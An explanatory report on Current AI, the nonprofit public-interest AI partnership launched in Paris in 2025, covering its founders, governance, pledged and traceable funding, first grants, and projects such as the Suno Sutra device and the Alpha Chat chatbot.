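# Current AI: who pledged the money, who governs it and what it has delivered since 2025

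## How Current AI began, what it set out to do and who runs it

Current AI is a nonprofit partnership of governments, foundations and companies that funds artificial intelligence for public rather than commercial ends. It began in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of world leaders in Paris, with about $400 million in pledges and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Martin Tisné, a philanthropy executive who helped organise the summit, founded the partnership. Ayah Bdeir, an engineer and entrepreneur, has run it since January 2026. Tisné worried at the launch that a few firms with closed systems could end up holding most of the power over AI, so the partnership set out to fund shared data, open software and outside scrutiny.

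### The basic terms

Public-interest AI means data, tools and systems built to serve the public rather than to earn a return for an owner. It overlaps only partly with open AI. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Toward public interest AI*, any open-source AI system that the alliance recognises as a digital public good can serve the public interest if people apply and govern it responsibly, but some public-interest systems are not open enough to earn that recognition. Hospital records, for example, could greatly help cancer researchers but should not be posted online.

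A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, though its maker may keep the code and training data private. Tisné defines openness more fully, as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" on safety grounds. Community review generally makes ordinary open-source software safer, whereas users of an open-weight model can easily remove its safety guardrails, and its maker cannot recall the weights after release.

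The AI stack is the set of layers that an AI product needs. *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), Tisné's essay for the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, describes four. The infrastructure layer consists of chips and the cloud platforms that rent out time on them. The model layer includes models such as GPT-4 or Claude and the tools that serve them to users. The data layer holds the information used to train and run the models, and the application layer is the product that a person or business uses. A clinic in Nairobi might run its own application, with Kenyan health records, on a French model in an American cloud. Tisné thinks that only the United States and China can hope to control every layer, and that other countries should decide which layers to own and which to share.

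### The launch in Paris

The two earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, dealt mostly with catastrophic risks. France wanted a wider agenda. Its special envoy on AI, Anne Bouverot, argued that talk of safety tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot", as Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* recounts. The official programme had five themes, with public-interest AI at the top. France's summit took place at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*.

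Tisné was France's special envoy for the public-interest theme at the summit, according to Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* describes him as a key organiser of the whole event. He was also chief executive of the AI Collaborative, a part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy that became one of Current AI's core partners. So he worked for the host government and led one of the funders, and both were backing the organisation he founded.

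Tisné's earlier career helps to explain Current AI's design. The Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné* credits him with founding the Open Government Partnership alongside the Obama White House and helping it grow to more than 70 countries. He also initiated the International Open Data Charter. Current AI similarly brings governments and private organisations together in one body, with open data among its main concerns. The AI Collaborative aimed to help regulate AI on democratic principles and give the public a voice in that regulation, whereas Current AI provides funding.

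The first public move came on Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit opened, when a group of technology leaders published a letter calling on governments, companies and civil society to create "new global public goods in AI". They asked for public datasets that researchers could use without exposing anyone's private information, and for incentives to develop smaller open models that use less energy. They also wanted safer, more transparent open-source AI and more research into how AI affects people in schools, hospitals and home care. They did not say exactly what the datasets would contain, though a passage about cancer research suggests they had medical data in mind.

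Reports differ on how many people signed. Kahn (2025), in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*, counted ten "initial signatories", while Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* gave the higher figure on the same day. The official list, in Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), has eleven names:

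- Niklas Adalberth, Norrsken Foundation
- Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha
- Eléonore Crespo, Pigment
- Clément Delangue, Hugging Face
- Brent Hoberman, Founders Forum
- Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn and the investment firm Greylock
- Ren Ito, Sakana AI
- Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI
- Patrick Pérez, Kyutai
- Fidji Simo, Instacart
- Anastasia Stasenko, Pleias

Eleven is the better number to use. "Initial" suggests that somebody joined after Kahn had seen the letter, though nobody has confirmed that.

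The signatories had interests of their own. Hugging Face runs a kind of marketplace for AI models, and Mistral offers open models alongside its paid ones, so both companies stood to gain from public spending on datasets and open software. The letter openly stated that start-ups were to "thrive using these shared tools". Simo also sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. All five of the organisations that Current AI listed as "supporters", a rank below its core partners, had a leader among the signatories, so treating the letter and the list as separate evidence of support would largely count the same backing twice.

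Kahn reported the plan in detail on 10 February, and Current AI formally launched the next day. Its seven core partners were the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Nine countries signed up as "country partners": Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Computer Weekly also reported nine governments but named ten, adding India, which is not on the official list.

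The launch was warmly received at the summit. António Guterres, the UN secretary general, called it "an important contribution" to spreading AI capacity around the world. Mitchell Baker, chair of the Mozilla Foundation, recalled that governments at Bletchley Park had framed open-source AI as a risk, and saw a major shift in Paris. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital was struck that the new body already had a budget, although this consisted of pledges made only hours earlier. In his view, the world had plenty of ethics committees and think tanks but no public institution that created AI assets globally.

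### Data, openness and accountability

At the launch Current AI named three areas of work, and the MacArthur Foundation lists the same three in its own statement.

The first is data, which Tisné regarded as the real bottleneck. Much of the information that could help to cure cancer, or help citizens to analyse what their government is doing, is not on the internet. Governments often hold it but do not make it easy to access, and in other cases they could assemble datasets that no private company can. Tisné's later essay for Groupe d'études géopolitiques uses breast cancer as an example. A model that helped to find a cure would need to learn from patients' treatment outcomes, and probably from their genes. Patients will share these records only if they trust that the data will not be used against them at work or when they apply for insurance or a mortgage. The work is therefore partly technical,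 because engineers have to find ways to separate the data from the model, and partly a matter of governance. Tisné says that few if any schemes for sharing data on these terms have reached a useful scale.

The second area, openness, covers open standards, open-source tools and small models. Tisné favoured small models at the launch because developers can check them for bias more easily and they tend to use less energy. His example of a good open tool-maker is ROOST, a nonprofit that gives away trust and safety software, which helps keep abuse off online services. He calls it an exception and argues that large companies pay for the open-source projects they use most, while volunteers maintain many of the less visible pieces those projects depend on.

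The third area, accountability, covers transparency, audits of models and datasets, and public engagement. The letter's signatories wanted a study of how AI changes home care for the people who give and receive it, which would fit here. A measure of AI's environmental impact would fit too. The partners promised "public engagement" in their joint release, but MacArthur promised "public oversight" in its statement, which is much stronger because people can engage with a decision without having any power over it.

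The two most prominent voices at the launch also disagreed about what the money was for. President Emmanuel Macron said that Current AI would give its partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power" and so help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". Tisné told Kahn that computing power was not the bottleneck, and described a coalition in which any country other than the United States and China was in much the same position. A national industrial policy and a global fund for public goods can share a budget for a while, but they would lead to different projects.

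The three areas could cover almost anything. Current AI's launch release narrowed them somewhat by listing healthcare, linguistic diversity, science, trust and safety, and AI auditing as priorities. The clearest example of a narrower programme is Culture Preservation, a grant programme Bdeir described in *Open Source Is Mischief*, a mid-2026 interview that Graham edited for the MIT Solve podcast. It grew out of her attempt, two years earlier, to make a flyer inviting people to an Iftar, the meal that ends each day's fast in Ramadan. The image generator she used produced small, nearly empty plates in neat rows, orange hummus, tabbouleh that was mostly rice, and no water. She spent about a day trying to find out why. Her explanation is that models learn from pictures of the Arab world, many of which come from Western and colonial sources. The programme funds AI that preserves and enriches cultures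 instead of flattening them, which places it somewhere between the data work and the original interest in languages.

Bdeir's mission for Current AI is wider than the one in the launch release. She wants to "build and orchestrate" a public-interest AI stack, from hardware to applications, through a strategy she calls "fund, build, bridge". In 2025 Current AI had presented itself mainly as a funder. Tisné's February 2026 essay instead describes it as a platform where middle-sized countries, developers, companies and philanthropies can work on a shared stack, and calls for investment in data and open source. The essay does not mention audits, although accountability was one of Current AI's three founding aims. This is weak evidence that accountability may have become a lower priority, since it comes from a single essay about sovereignty.

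### Who runs it

The launch release names partners, supporters and champions, but no board. Three months later, on 13 May 2025, Current AI (2025) announced a governing body, the Interim Committee, to guide the start-up phase. Tisné chaired it, and the other members came from the French government, the MacArthur, Ford and McGovern foundations, and Salesforce, the American business-software company. The committee planned to build permanent governance within six months.

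Google was the only one of the seven core partners without a place, if Tisné's position as chair counts as the AI Collaborative's. The reason is unclear, but its absence may have suited both sides, since Google sells proprietary AI and would have helped choose which alternatives to it got money.

No government except France had a seat on the committee either, so Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Switzerland, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria had no vote. The last four gave the partnership its best claim to be global. Current AI kept up its ties with some of these countries, and in July 2025 it announced a deeper partnership with Morocco at a national AI conference in Rabat. Apart from the French state, every organisation on the committee was American or depended on American philanthropy, which is slightly at odds with Tisné's later call for a "non-aligned" AI.

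On 16 July 2025, two months into the committee's six-month period, Current AI advertised for its first chief executive, to be based in Paris. The six months ended in mid-November. Bdeir started in January 2026, eleven months after the launch, so the organisation had no permanent head for most of its first year.

Bdeir had previously led AI strategy at Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser and a long-standing advocate of open-source software. Before that she founded littleBits, a company that sold magnetic electronic blocks which children snapped together into working gadgets. It raised more than $60 million and reached some 20,000 schools before she sold it in 2019. Her case for openness, that people should be able to take a technology apart, comes from the same background. She told MIT Solve that Current AI is "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization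 at once", and admitted that this makes it complicated to run.

A permanent board seems to exist. Tisné's author biography on the website of Groupe d'études géopolitiques describes him as a founder and "Chair of the Board of Current AI". The page is undated but links to his essay of February 2026. It does not name the other directors or explain how they got their seats, so it is unknown whether Google or any further government has joined the board. It is also unknown whether the Interim Committee met its deadline.

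Current AI's legal form is also unclear. It calls itself a partnership, while Kahn and Computer Weekly called it a foundation. According to Tisné's biography, he founded the "Current AI association", which is the most specific of the three terms. An association is a common legal form for nonprofits in France, and a Paris-based chief executive would be consistent with French registration. But two registry searches found no entry for Current AI, so its legal form and country of registration remain unconfirmed.

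The launch release, the 2025 announcements and Bdeir's interview also do not give the decision rules, which matter more than the label. They do not state how many votes each funder has, whether a larger pledge brings more votes, who selects grants and by what criteria, or what directors must do when a grant would benefit their employer. Current AI may have such rules in its statutes or on its website. Tisné's position shows why they are needed. He chairs the board while running the AI Collaborative, one of the organisations that fund the work. Funders often sit on the boards of nonprofits they support, and a published rule on when such directors must withdraw from a decision would address most of the concern.

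## What was pledged, by whom and on what terms

The French government pledged €100 million to Current AI. The other six core partners have not published how much each of them pledged, so outsiders cannot tell whether France is the largest funder. They also cannot tell how much of the $400 million is cash or when the money is due.

### Pledge, commitment and disbursement

A pledge is a public promise of money, which may not be legally binding. A commitment is money that a funder has formally agreed to provide, usually in a signed agreement, whether or not it has paid yet. A disbursement is money that the funder has paid out.

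The amounts pledged, committed and disbursed for the same grant can differ widely. Suppose, hypothetically, that a foundation announces at a summit that it will give Current AI $10 million. Its board later approves only $8 million and signs an agreement to pay $2 million a year for four years. After a year, the foundation has paid $2 million, and Current AI has passed $500,000 of that to a university that records a rare language. The foundation can truthfully report that it pledged $10 million, committed $8 million and disbursed $2 million, and Current AI can report that it disbursed $500,000. Adding these four figures would give $20.5 million, although only $2 million has left the foundation's account.

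The form of a pledge also matters. A technology company might pay part of its pledge in computing time, valued at the price it charges customers rather than the lower cost of providing it. A foundation might count "aligned" spending, meaning grants it makes directly to other organisations for similar work. That money may do a lot of good, but Current AI neither receives nor controls it.

Current AI described the money at the launch as an "initial $400 million investment", while Kahn called it an "initial endowment". Strictly, an endowment is capital that a foundation invests to fund itself from the returns. If Current AI held $400 million on those terms and spent 5% a year, it would have $20 million a year, compared with $80 million a year if it spent the whole sum over five years. No published document supports the strict reading, and Kahn probably meant only that the backers were providing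 start-up money.

By July 2025, when it was looking for a chief executive, Current AI described itself as "backed by over $400 million". A year later, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* put "total commitments" at more than $400 million. Journalists often use "pledge" and "commitment" interchangeably, and neither Current AI nor its backers have published any formal agreements, so the article's wording doesn't establish that the backers had gone beyond their summit promises.

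### France and the other governments

The Next Web reported that France "seeded" Current AI with €100 million, about $103 million at the time of the launch. "Seeded" suggests that France has already paid, but the article gives no payment date or schedule.

It is also unclear which French budget the money comes from. French officials have publicly linked Current AI to one spending programme, AI Pioneers, which helps companies and laboratories to pay for ambitious AI research. The programme belongs to France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan. Current AI's part in it seems to have grown:

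- In September 2025 the programme's rules, France 2030's *Appel à projets des Pionniers de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), gave Current AI a very small role. Its experts might be asked for help with projects that had a European dimension.
- In May 2026 the French office in charge of the plan announced that the programme's third phase was opening "in strategic partnership with Current AI". The announcement, the General Secretariat for Investment's *France 2030* (2026), also describes the arrangement as a "potential collaboration", so the two sides may not have settled it.
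- In June 2026 an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *AI Pioneers* (2026), went further. European partners in a project "may access funding from the Current AI Foundation".

Such an arrangement makes practical sense because France 2030 funds only work done in France, so a German or Finnish laboratory that joins a French company's project needs money from elsewhere. But the money would flow out of Current AI into a programme that France designed to strengthen its own technological sovereignty, so the arrangement does not explain where France's €100 million comes from.

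The programme shows how aligned spending could make it unclear whether a government has kept its pledge. Third-phase projects run from €3 million to €8 million, according to *AI Pioneers*, so twelve at the top of that range would total €96 million. If France counted them towards its pledge to Current AI, it could nearly meet the pledge by funding companies it meant to support anyway. There is no evidence that France counts this way. A published agreement would make clear what counts, but the General Secretariat for Investment gave no figure for Current AI in its May announcement, though it said France's AI research clusters receive nearly €360 million.

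The other governments endorsed the partnership, but no amount has been published for any of them. At the launch, they mostly promised policies to develop AI inclusively, encourage innovation at home and cooperate with other countries. Current AI listed "other leading governments" among the sources of the $400 million, so one or more of them may have offered cash. However, France is the only country listed as both a core partner and a country partner.

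The number of countries differs between versions of the launch release. The version on the MacArthur Foundation's website looks like an advance copy for journalists, because it gives the date Current AI's website would go live. In that copy, Current AI counted eight supporting governments but listed nine country partners. The two numbers agree if the eight exclude France, and Kahn also counted France plus eight others. In the newswire version, Current AI raised the count to ten and named only Chile, Finland, Germany and Nigeria. Computer Weekly's list, with India added, would explain the higher number. India may have joined at the last moment, or someone may have expected it to.

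Morocco was on the list of country partners from the first day, so it is fair to call it a founding member. That status does not show whether it pledged money, and Current AI mentioned no contribution from either side in its July 2025 announcement about Morocco.

### The foundations

The AI Collaborative is the funder closest to Current AI, since Tisné, who founded Current AI, also ran the AI Collaborative. At the launch, Current AI listed it immediately after the French government as a source of the $400 million. Press enquiries went to an AI Collaborative email address, so it was lending at least some staff time to the new organisation, which had no employees of its own. A funder can value that kind of help largely as it likes, and neither organisation has published a figure for the AI Collaborative's contribution.

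The MacArthur Foundation describes itself as a "founding partner" of Current AI. Its *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives the $400 million total with which the foundation and others launched Current AI, but not the foundation's own share. A web search also found no MacArthur grant to Current AI, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because search engines miss many of the grants that foundations list in their own databases.

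The Ford Foundation is on the list of core partners, and Kahn named it as one of the main philanthropic funders, but both versions of the launch release leave it out of the paragraph that names the other funders. That paragraph opens with "other funders" in the advance copy and "other funders and partners" on the newswire. The change may be stylistic, or someone may have added "and partners" because not every organisation in the paragraph had pledged money.

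Ford and MacArthur also support AI work through other channels, and that money can easily be mistaken for funding for Current AI. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes grants from a separate coalition that includes MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy to which the AI Collaborative belongs. These grants share some of Current AI's aims and funders, but they are not a new pledge to it.

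The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which focuses on AI and data for public purposes, has published enough detail about its grants for a rough check. According to its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, it made 149 grants totaling $75.8 million in 2025. The average was about $510,000, and the largest was $1.25 million, to the Aspen Institute. Neither Current AI nor the AI Collaborative is on its list of grantees.

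This does not mean that McGovern broke a promise. It may have paid in 2024 or 2026, or agreed to pay later. It may have offered the help of its in-house technical teams, who advise grantees on matters such as data governance and the evaluation of models. Or it may count its own grants as aligned spending, and several of those from 2025 would qualify:

- $320,000 to the Open Data Charter, which Tisné initiated, for work on open-data law
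- $415,500 to CLEAR Global for multilingual voice services for people in crises
- $500,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology for its AI Governance Lab

McGovern might well have made all three grants even if Current AI had never existed. If much of the $400 million would have been given anyway, the partnership has brought less new money into the field than that.

McGovern's budget also limits how much it can plausibly have pledged. France's contribution leaves about $297 million of the $400 million, or nearly $50 million for each of the other six core partners if they shared it equally. That would be about two-thirds of what McGovern gave away in 2025, but about 0.3% of Ford's $16 billion endowment. The shares are therefore probably very unequal. Unless other governments contributed heavily, Ford, MacArthur, the Omidyar Network or the two companies would have to provide most of the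 rest.

### The companies

No amount or period has been published for Google's or Salesforce's contribution, and it is not known whether they promised cash, computing power or something else. The difference could be large for Google, which sells cloud computing and could meet a pledge partly from its own data centres. A contribution of computing power would suit Macron's plans for Current AI better than Tisné's.

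The launch documents named Google as the backer, but by July 2026 The Next Web was naming DeepMind instead. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, so both names almost certainly refer to a single contribution. Responsibility for the pledge may have moved within the company, but imprecise reporting would explain the change equally well.

Hugging Face, Instacart, Sakana AI, Pleias and the Norrsken Foundation were only "supporters". Kahn reasonably guessed from this lower rank that they had committed less money, but they may have committed none. The only support from them that anyone described at the launch was their leaders' signatures on the open letter.

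### How much of the $400 million is traceable

France's €100 million was worth about 26% of the total at the February 2025 exchange rate, and would be worth 30% if the euro rose to $1.20. The remaining 70% to 74%, roughly $280 million to $300 million, cannot be traced to a named backer and a specific amount.

The names have also changed. The table compares the funders named in the text of Current AI's launch release, the core partners in the list attached to the advance copy, and the backers in the most recent press account.

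| Backer | Published sum | Release text, February 2025 | Core partner list, February 2025 | The Next Web, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French government | €100 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Collaborative | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| MacArthur Foundation | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ford Foundation | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| McGovern Foundation | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | None | Yes | Yes | As DeepMind |
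| Salesforce | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

McGovern and the AI Collaborative are missing from the 2026 account, but a short news article seldom names every funder, and neither organisation has announced it is leaving. McGovern also sat on the Interim Committee three months after the launch.

General web searches found no new pledge to Current AI from any government, foundation or company since February 2025. The AI summit in India in February 2026 would have been a natural occasion for one, but five months later the total was still a little over $400 million, almost exactly the same as in July 2025. A small Indian or corporate pledge could go unnoticed in a total reported as "more than" $400 million, but one of $50 million or $100 million would probably have changed the headline figure.

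### The goal of $2.5 billion

At its launch, Current AI aimed to "raise a total of $2.5 billion over the next five years". The word "total" and the description of the $400 million as "initial" strongly suggest that the goal includes the opening sum. If so, the partnership began with 16% of its goal and had $2.1 billion left to raise. If the $2.5 billion is additional, the full amount would be $2.9 billion and the opening share about 14%. The five-year deadline applies to the goal, and no backer has said that its share of the first $400 million will arrive within that time.

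The goal is missing from the advance copy of the release but appears in the newswire version and MacArthur's statement, so the partners may not have agreed to publish it until shortly before the launch.

Current AI would reach its goal by February 2030 if it raised an average of $500 million a year. At that pace it would have had about $708 million by July 2026, seventeen months after the launch, which is some $300 million more than the reported total. A slow start was to be expected, because fundraising is rarely steady and Current AI had no permanent chief executive for most of its first year. But to reach the goal on time, it would now have to raise about $586 million in new money every year, more than all its founding backers together promised in Paris.

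The target may also have become easier to meet. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that Current AI was aiming to "mobilise" $2.5 billion, whereas the launch release used the word "raise". Mobilised money can include spending by others as well as money an organisation obtains for itself. If Current AI paid €1 million to a Finnish laboratory in an AI Pioneers project and France paid €8 million to the French company leading the project, Current AI would have raised nothing but could claim to have mobilised €9 million. It could make similar claims about the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, a donor group it promised at the launch to work with closely.

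One verb in a news article is weak evidence of a change in policy, and the reporter may have chosen it. Mobilising money can also be a sensible aim for an organisation that wants to coordinate other funders. But it requires a rule for counting the money, because Current AI, France and a foundation could each include the same €9 million in their own totals. The start date also needs to be specified, because five years from the launch would end in February 2030, but five years from the 2026 report would end in the summer of 2031.

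## What Current AI has paid out and built

By July 2026, seventeen months after its launch, Current AI had awarded $3.2 million in grants, or 0.8% of the $400 million its backers had pledged. Its total spending must be higher, because that figure excludes staff and product costs. Current AI had also helped design a handheld device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages, launched an experimental chatbot and agreed to work with the Japanese company Sakana AI.

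### The fund, build, bridge strategy

Current AI's strategy has three parts, according to Granted AI, an online directory of grants. Under "fund", Current AI makes grants to developers with roots in the communities they work for. Under "build", it develops the whole AI stack, from hardware to applications, using open components that outsiders can audit. Under "bridge", it creates resources that the wider public-interest AI movement can share, and helps groups in that movement work together.

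One project can fall under several parts. The chatbot Alpha Chat is a product, but getting the ten organisations that assembled it to cooperate was bridging work. If Current AI paid any of them for a component, that was also funding. A budget split three ways would need a rule for such cases.

### The first grants

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, as The Next Web reported. The grants averaged $800,000, well above the McGovern Foundation's 2025 average of about $510,000. The money supports datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems.

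According to a machine-written news article, the four are Masakhane, the Institute for Worldmaking, Portal sem Porteiras and the African Internet Rights Alliance. The names are plausible, since Masakhane runs a hub for African languages and Portal sem Porteiras is a Portuguese name, which would fit the Brazilian project. But automated articles can get such details wrong, so the list is provisional. It also doesn't include the amount for each recipient.

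The African datasets fit Tisné's view that data is the real bottleneck. A model learns a language from large amounts of text or recorded speech, which are plentiful for English and scarce for many African languages. Recording speakers, transcribing what they say and checking the result is slow work, but developers can reuse a good dataset to train later models.

This grant is easy to confuse with LINGUA Africa, an open call for language projects that the Masakhane African Languages Hub launched with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The 26 projects that LINGUA Africa selected also cover more than 50 African languages, in 47 countries. If Masakhane is Current AI's grantee, the two programmes could be funding different work on many of the same languages, or parts of the same work. Current AI could clarify its contribution by listing the recordings and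 texts that its grant produced.

The African and Amazonian projects also raise different questions about who controls the data. A language dataset is most useful when many developers can download it, but a company can then train a commercial model on it and give the speakers nothing in return. A licence can forbid this, though a small community would struggle to enforce it. The Amazon tools avoid the problem by keeping the data on local machines, under the community's physical control, but outside researchers cannot easily check the data or build on it. The project could therefore serve the public interest without producing open data, as with the hospital records in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's account.

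Current AI's grant for audit tools suggests that it has not abandoned accountability. One grant is a modest commitment, but it is better evidence than the absence of audits from Tisné's February 2026 essay.

It is less clear how the four grants relate to Culture Preservation, Bdeir's programme for AI that preserves and enriches cultures. The language and Amazon projects clearly belong there. Audit tools could too, if they measure which cultures a model misrepresents. Such a tool could check thousands of images like Bdeir's faulty Iftar table for a pattern of errors. Correcting those errors would then require better pictures, chosen and labelled by people who know the food. The $3.2 million may therefore be the programme's first round, or it may also cover other work.

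Current AI has mostly found partners through direct contact and has seldom published competitive calls, according to Granted AI, though a directory like this is weak evidence. Direct selection has advantages for this kind of work, since a village network in the Amazon is unlikely to have a professional grant writer. But without an open call, outsiders cannot see who else might have done the work, and the selection depends heavily on whom the staff and board already know.

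### Suno Sutra

Suno Sutra ("suno" is Hindi for "listen") is a pocket-sized device that people use mainly by speaking to it. This helps people who cannot read or whose language is awkward to type. It works in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI developed it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, and they unveiled it at India's AI summit in February 2026.

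A voice assistant usually uses speech-recognition software to turn the speaker's words into text, a language model to write a reply, and a speech synthesiser to read the reply aloud. Many assistants send at least part of this work to a data centre. Suno Sutra runs its AI on the device, so it can work without a mobile signal, and conversations need not leave the device.

A pocket-sized offline device has limited memory and battery power, so it needs small models, which generally know less and make more mistakes than large ones. It also cannot provide today's crop prices or a new benefits rule until somebody updates it. Tisné preferred small models partly because developers can easily check them for bias. That may matter more here, since users with no connection have few ways to check an answer.

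Asianet Newsable describes Suno Sutra as a "reference device", a working design for others to copy and adapt. It is open source, so a manufacturer could build a version for health workers, and a university could add a language. Current AI could therefore succeed without selling any devices, if other people make and use them. An early sign of interest is the VYOMA Innovation Challenge, an Indian contest for offline voice AI that builds on the design. But a contest produces more prototypes, and much work would remain before a farmer could buy a device and get it repaired.

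Asianet Newsable credits the device to both partners jointly, but Bhashini specialises in language technology and Bdeir spent years making hardware, which suggests that Bhashini handled the language technology and Current AI the hardware. India's government helped to make Current AI's first hardware even though India was not on the official list of country partners at the Paris launch.

### Alpha Chat

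Current AI launched Alpha Chat in Geneva in July 2026. The chatbot is the first milestone of AI Potluck, a twelve-month project. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* describes the project's aim as an easy-to-use AI product "assembled entirely out of open source components". "Entirely" probably refers to software, since there are few open designs for the chips that run large models.

Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built Alpha Chat in seven weeks. Together they supplied the model, safety tools and computing power. Hugging Face was one of the launch "supporters", and its chief executive had already signed the open letter. Mozilla is Bdeir's former employer.

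The model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. At its release, they published the weights, the training data and the recipes for using that data, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. This makes it much more open than an ordinary open-weight model. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training data covers more than 1,000 languages, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*. The developers also took steps to respect website owners' opt-outs, remove personal information and stop the model from memorising passages.

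Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open-weight models, as EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* explains. The evaluation considered four things:

- whether the origins of the training data are sound
- how open the model is
- how its makers govern it
- how well it handles different languages

General ability, such as answering hard questions or writing code, is not on the list. The Swiss AI Initiative calls Apertus competitive with the best open models of the same size, but users can't infer from that how Alpha Chat would compare with ChatGPT or Claude. The choice makes sense for a project meant to show that an open stack can work, though people picking a chatbot for everyday use may care more about how good its answers are.

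Alpha Chat also differs from commercial chatbots in its design. It does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting for as long as possible. Users can see how much time and energy they have used, and can delete all their data with one click. A "transparent view" shows which tools the chatbot is using, such as a search tool, which helps users check where an answer came from. The view does not show why the model chose particular words, which is much harder to find out even when the weights and training data are public.

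Current AI and its partners operate Alpha Chat, and EPFL stresses that it neither runs the chatbot nor manages its user data. The model's openness does not determine how long users' conversations are stored or who can read them, so users need to consult Alpha Chat's own privacy terms.

The Swiss institutions had trained Apertus, the most expensive part, before Current AI selected it, so the seven weeks were spent on assembly. Most of the other contributors probably adapted tools they already had. Reusing existing work is an efficient use of a small budget, and it fits Bdeir's wish to "orchestrate" a stack as well as build one. Alpha Chat is therefore stronger evidence of Current AI's ability to bring partners together than of its ability to make new technology.

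In October 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative presented Apertus 1.5, which can take in more than text, reason before it answers and handle longer documents. Alpha Chat could gain these abilities without Current AI paying for any training, which is another advantage of depending on an outside model. If the Swiss institutions stopped work on Apertus, Current AI would have to find another model or support development itself, though the published code and data would at least allow someone to continue.

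Alpha Chat is still a prototype. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* announces version 0.2, with a focus on the user's own language and data. By convention, a version number below 1.0 means the developers do not consider the software finished. Neither EPFL nor The Next Web gave user numbers or test results at the launch. The twelve-month project should end around mid-2027, which would be a fairer time to judge whether it has produced something people choose to use.

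### The agreement with Sakana AI

Current AI and Sakana AI, another of the launch "supporters", have agreed on a plan to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that are underserved by the big models. Unlike the device and the chatbot, the stack has not been built yet.

Sakana AI has since announced a project that might contribute to it. At a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October 2026, the company said it would train its own family of language models, provisionally named Sakana Sawara. Sakana AI (2026) hopes to release the first, a small one, in spring 2027. A small Japanese model would suit a shared stack if the company made it open. The connection is a guess based on the timing and the common interest in Japanese, and Sakana AI also has commercial reasons to want its own model.

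The company's chief executive, David Ha, told the symposium that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on, lose value faster than almost any other financial asset in history. If he is right, a public funder should hesitate to spend heavily on training a model that may be out of date within a year. It would usually do better to buy datasets and reusable tools. Current AI's African grant and its use of someone else's model are consistent with that approach.

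The Sakana agreement is also a good example of bridging, as are the partnership with Morocco and the possible role in France's AI Pioneers programme. Such agreements could affect how Current AI counts progress towards its $2.5 billion goal. EPFL, Granted AI and The Next Web all use "mobilise" for that goal, so the looser verb is probably Current AI's own. Under that wording, Current AI might be able to count money that Sakana AI spends on the shared stack.

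### How much Current AI has spent

The 0.8% figure is $3.2 million in grants divided by $400 million in pledges. Neither number is a good measure of what Current AI has received or spent.

The backers may be paying in instalments, so the total pledged may exceed the amount due so far. If they were paying evenly over five years, about $113 million would have been due by July 2026, and the grants would still amount to only 2.8% of that.

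Besides making grants, Current AI has to pay its staff, and it presumably paid some of the engineering costs of Suno Sutra and the cost of running Alpha Chat. If, hypothetically, it employed 20 people at an average cost of $150,000 a year, its payroll would be $3 million a year, nearly as much as the $3.2 million it has granted so far. With product costs, total spending could be several times the grant total, although even $20 million would be only 5% of the pledges.

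The Next Web wrote that Current AI had "handed" the money to the four organisations, but funders often announce a grant in full and pay it in stages. If Current AI does this, the $3.2 million is the amount it committed, and it had paid out less by July.

Annual accounts would resolve most of this by separating grants from salaries and product costs and showing how much cash had arrived from the backers. The accounts for 2025 would cover only the start-up year. Those for 2026, which would include the first grants and both products, cannot be complete until 2027. Even the 2026 accounts would leave out part of the products' full cost, because partners contributed their own work and technology, and Swiss institutions paid to develop Apertus.

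### The pace of other funds

Two American funds that started after Current AI have given away more money. A coalition of ten philanthropies announced one of them, Humanity AI, in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, opened the other, the People-First AI Fund, in September 2025.

Humanity AI made its first grants in May 2026, seven months after its announcement. The Mellon Foundation, a member of the coalition, put the total at more than $18 million, but only $8 million of that went to named organisations. The coalition had set aside the other $10 million for an open call, which did not open for applications until September (Humanity AI, 2026). The $8 million is therefore the right figure to compare with Current AI's $3.2 million.

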